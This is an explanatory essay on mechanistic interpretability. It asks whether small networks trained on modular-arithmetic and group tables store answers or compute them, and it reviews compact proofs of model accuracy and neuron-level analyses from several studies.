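A network should need a larger total weight size to reach the same lead on the random tables, given what Varma and colleagues found when they randomized some of the table's answers.

Sparsity means how few of its weights or neurons a network uses. To measure it, the researcher could count the neurons that affect each cell and the cells that each neuron affects. Gu and colleagues prove that a network can always fit its training cells by constructing one in which each ReLU neuron is active on only one cell. The neuron for 5 + 4 receives 1 if the first number is 5, another 1 if the second is 4, and a constant −1.5. The total is 0.5 on that cell and negative on all others, so the neuron outputs 0 for every other input. A network with 512 neurons has too few to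 store 9,409 answers this way. Each neuron would have to affect at least 18 cells on average, and probably many more.

This overlap complicates the test of removing single neurons. Deleting one neuron from a crowded network could cause errors all over the table even if the network only stores answers, so widespread errors alone aren't evidence of an algorithm. The researcher would have to check whether the cells that fail follow a rule, such as all having the same difference a − b. The networks trained on random tables would show how often such a pattern appears by chance.

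If the network learns addition but can't fit the random table with the same size and training, that suggests it isn't storing the addition table cell by cell. Song and Ye made a similar comparison using fitting time, on division tables and on random data of the same size as the training half. When random data took up about 2 percent of a network's estimated capacity, the network needed roughly 15 epochs to fit the data, and at 51 percent it needed about 3,600. Their smaller networks learned to answer held-out division problems before they could have fitted the same amount of random data.

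Several groups have done parts of this experiment. Gu and colleagues compared the two kinds of table, but they trained on 30 percent of each and reported accuracy. Basareh and colleagues trained on a complete random table, but only to find the narrowest network that could store it. None of them compared the insides of networks trained on all of one table with those of networks trained on all of the other. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. If a run takes 3.7 minutes, as one did on the addition table modulo 113, a hundred runs would take about six hours on a single graphics card.

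## Does a proof shorter than checking every input show an algorithm?

A researcher can prove exactly how accurate a network is on a finite table by running it on every input, which takes 12,769 runs for addition modulo 113. This proof treats the network as a black box, so it works equally well for the storage network and for one that adds.

A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works. If the network uses the same parts to compute many sums, a proof might check those parts once instead of checking every sum. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to grade explanations of networks.

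### From an explanation to a guarantee

Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads a network's weights and returns a guaranteed accuracy, such as 95 percent. The argument shows that the network's true accuracy is never below this guarantee, whatever the weights are. Where the explanation of how the network works leaves something out, the program assumes the worst, so a wrong explanation can only lower the guarantee. Gross and colleagues judge a proof by how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy and how much computation the program needs.

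Some guarantees of a network's accuracy need no explanation of how it works. In episode 40 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross points out that accuracy is at least 0 percent by definition, and that running half the inputs can prove 50 percent. An explanation has to prove higher accuracy than running inputs one by one could in the same time. Only the time taken to check the proof counts, not the time a researcher spends finding it.

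Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The 151 networks they trained from different random starts got 99.92 percent of inputs right on average. The networks attend much more to larger numbers (adding 1 to a number multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4) and copy whatever they attend to.

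One proof needs to consider only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Take the input 10, 50, 20, 30. The team proved that if a network of this kind answers 50 on all the simpler inputs built from the same numbers, such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30, then it must answer 50 here too. That leaves about 87,000 combinations of the three numbers. These are the results for that proof and two others, out of 102 that the team tried:

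| Proof | Operations (estimated) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Consider at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third saves much less and loses another 25 points.

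The loss comes largely from small errors that the proof has to account for. In these networks, one pattern in the attention weights is about 600 times as strong as the next. The network produces that pattern by multiplying several matrices together, each with a little noise. A very short proof simplifies each matrix separately and has to assume that the leftover noise combines in the worst possible way. The noise mostly cancels in practice, but under that assumption the proof guarantees nothing.

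### What a stored table allows

In the storage network for addition modulo 113, changing one pair of neurons can make one sum wrong without affecting the other 12,768. A program that never checks that pair can't detect the change, so it can't guarantee that the sum is right. If it checks half the pairs, it can guarantee at most 50 percent accuracy, so the guarantee again grows linearly with the number of pairs checked. A tight proof with fewer steps than the table has cells therefore rules out a separate entry for every cell.

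A proof's length has to be compared with the number of cells, not with the computation needed to run the network on every input, because even a stored table can have a proof far shorter than that computation. Running the storage network on every sum takes about 37 billion multiplications by output weights, because each run uses all 25,538 neurons. Someone who knows the layout can instead prove 100 percent accuracy by reading each of the network's 8.7 million weights once and checking that every pair stores the right answer, which takes about 4,000 times less computation.

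The stricter comparison is hard to pass when p is small. A proof has to read every weight, since any weight it skipped could be large enough to make the answers wrong. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has 226,048 weights, about 18 times the number of cells. Modulo 997, the same design would have fewer weights than cells, so a proof that did little more than read each weight once would pass. But at that size the network is already very unlikely to have room for the table. A proof would still test the explanation, because it shows that the structure a researcher describes is enough to produce the right answers.

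### Neurons as rectangles

In a proof about a modular addition network, the part about the neurons is the hard part to shorten. Zhong and colleagues worked out what the neurons of their Pizza network compute by running the network on every pair of inputs. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a description of the neurons that doesn't require running the network on every pair.

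They trained the same kind of network, a one-layer transformer with fixed attention and 512 neurons, on 80 percent of the addition table modulo 59. It gets all 3,481 sums right. As in the networks of He and colleagues, most neurons follow one main frequency and the output phase is about twice the input phase. Yip and colleagues recognized this as a way of estimating an integral, the area under a curve. With ω standing for 2πk / p, and φ running once around the circle from −π to π, the integral is

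∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is two thirds of the circle procedure's score for candidate c. Adding up thin rectangles is a standard way to estimate an area, and each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase φ sets the rectangle's position, its output multiplied by the wave in its output weights sets the height, and the strength of its weights sets the width.

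Eight evenly spaced neurons are enough to see this work. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, with phases 45 degrees apart. Four of the neurons receive a negative total and return zero. These are the other four, scoring the right answer, 2:

| Phase | Neuron's output | Output wave for 2 | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.11 | −0.97 | −0.11 |
| 90° | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 135° | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
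| 180° | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.14 |

The heights add up to 0.89. Each rectangle is an eighth of a full turn wide, or 0.785, which gives an area of 0.70. The exact value is 0.67. (In the real network, the scores are also multiplied by the Pizza factor, which is the same for every neuron of one frequency.)

The proof bounds how far the rectangles can be from the true area. The curve is never steeper than 2, so the height at a neuron's phase can differ from the height at a nearby point by at most twice the distance between them. This limit doesn't depend on a, b or c, so a single pass over the neurons gives a bound that covers every sum and every candidate answer. The computation required grows with the number of neurons plus p, here 512 + 59. Checking the neurons by enumeration means computing 512 outputs for each of the 3,481 inputs, or about 1.8 million.

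The main network uses four frequencies. The errors below are shares of the integral's average size, so a bound under 100 percent is better than ignoring the neurons altogether:

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The limits are more than ten times the actual errors, partly because the neurons' phases are crowded in some places and sparse in others. Errors from neighbouring places partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for that with little computation. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron's input and output shared a main frequency. In those 100 networks, the integral was a close fit for 82 percent of the frequencies, with actual errors below 0.1, whereas ignoring the neurons would give an error of 0.85. The median limit for that 82 percent was 0.40.

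These figures bound one error inside the network, but they don't guarantee that any sum comes out right. ReLU equals half the input plus half its absolute value, and the bound covers only the absolute-value half. The other half contributes nothing to the ideal integral, but it affects the trained network's scores. With both halves, the Clock formula explains 98 percent of the variation in the scores and the Pizza formula explains 86 percent. With only the absolute-value half, the Clock formula explains 85 percent and the Pizza formula 99 percent.

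Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency in most neurons. This second wave raises the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza method is weakest. So this network uses the Pizza method with a correction that makes its scores look like the Clock's.

### A proof that failed on half the networks

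Two groups had explained networks trained on the 120 shuffles of five objects, one with matrices and the other with cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn an explanation into a proof, using this procedure:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, by assigning each real neuron a role.
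2. For each pair of shuffles, find how far the right answer leads in the ideal network.
3. Find the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

The coset account gave a guarantee of 0 percent on all 100 networks. According to Wu and colleagues, it doesn't constrain the weights enough. It identifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but many different weights would produce the same cancellations, and some of those weights wouldn't work. It also puts few limits on the output weights. The matrix account of Chughtai and colleagues doesn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

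Wu and colleagues found some of the missing structure. The network learns a small set of points, and each shuffle's matrix rearranges them. In the simplest case, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Cosets appear because many shuffles send a given point to the same place. Each neuron handles one pair of points, so a complete set here needs 25 neurons. In the ideal network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer. The right answer therefore wins by the same margin for all 14,400 input pairs, and one run is enough to measure that margin.

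This account also explains why networks learn some matrices more often than others of the same size. They learn one set of 4 by 4 matrices, which needs at least 25 neurons, more often than another set, which needs at least 100.

The new proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for running every pair. Its average guarantee was 50.4 percent, but hardly any network was near that average. The guarantee was at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks and zero for about half. The team inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the team's account, some by lacking neurons for certain pairs of points. Without the networks that departed in these ways, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent.

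A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. The coset pattern is in the neurons of every network that Wu and colleagues examined, yet a proof based on it guaranteed nothing. A proof can also fail because the researcher assumed a worse case than necessary when translating the explanation into a program. Interventions, on the other hand, can support a wrong explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that they knew couldn't work the way the coset account describes, and the results still supported that account.

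The evidence against a stored table is that the ideal network has so few parts and that the real network stays close enough to it to give the same answers. The threefold saving in computation would not by itself rule out a table, because the amount of work the program does still grows with the number of pairs. The saving comes from not scoring all 120 candidates separately for each pair.

### Proofs for larger networks

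*Compact Proofs* covers one task and one simple architecture. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to apply its method more widely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, says in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that it aims to combine interpretability with formal verification, in the hope of ruling out dangerous behaviour in unforeseen situations.

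Researchers have had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe a network's activity at many layers with a short list of features. The resulting bound is informative for a single layer of neurons in a small language model that writes children's stories. It guarantees nothing for the whole model, mainly because features interact inside the neurons and the errors accumulate.

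Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove an upper bound on how far a simplified stand-in for a language model's layer can differ from the real layer on inputs close to a given sentence. Retraining one stand-in for GPT-2 lowered that bound by about 90 percent. Because the bound covers only inputs near one sentence, it does not establish accuracy on all inputs, which can be proved when the task has a finite table.

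### One algorithm or several?

A proof supports only the facts it uses. In Filan's interview, Gross explains that the first big saving on the largest-of-four task needs just one insight, that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. Networks that choose that number in different ways could have the same proof. He also says short proofs are possible only because networks "don't treat every input specially", which is a claim about shared structure and doesn't identify the algorithm.

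Comparing proofs can still help us choose between explanations. If two explanations take the same amount of computation to check, the one that gives a tighter guarantee captures more of what the network does. But two descriptions of the same calculation, such as one using sines and cosines and another using runs of neighbours on a circle, might give equally tight guarantees for the same amount of computation.

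For modular addition, even the first step is incomplete. Yip and colleagues list what a short proof of a whole network's accuracy would still need, including bounds on the terms their calculation leaves out and a short description of all the weights.
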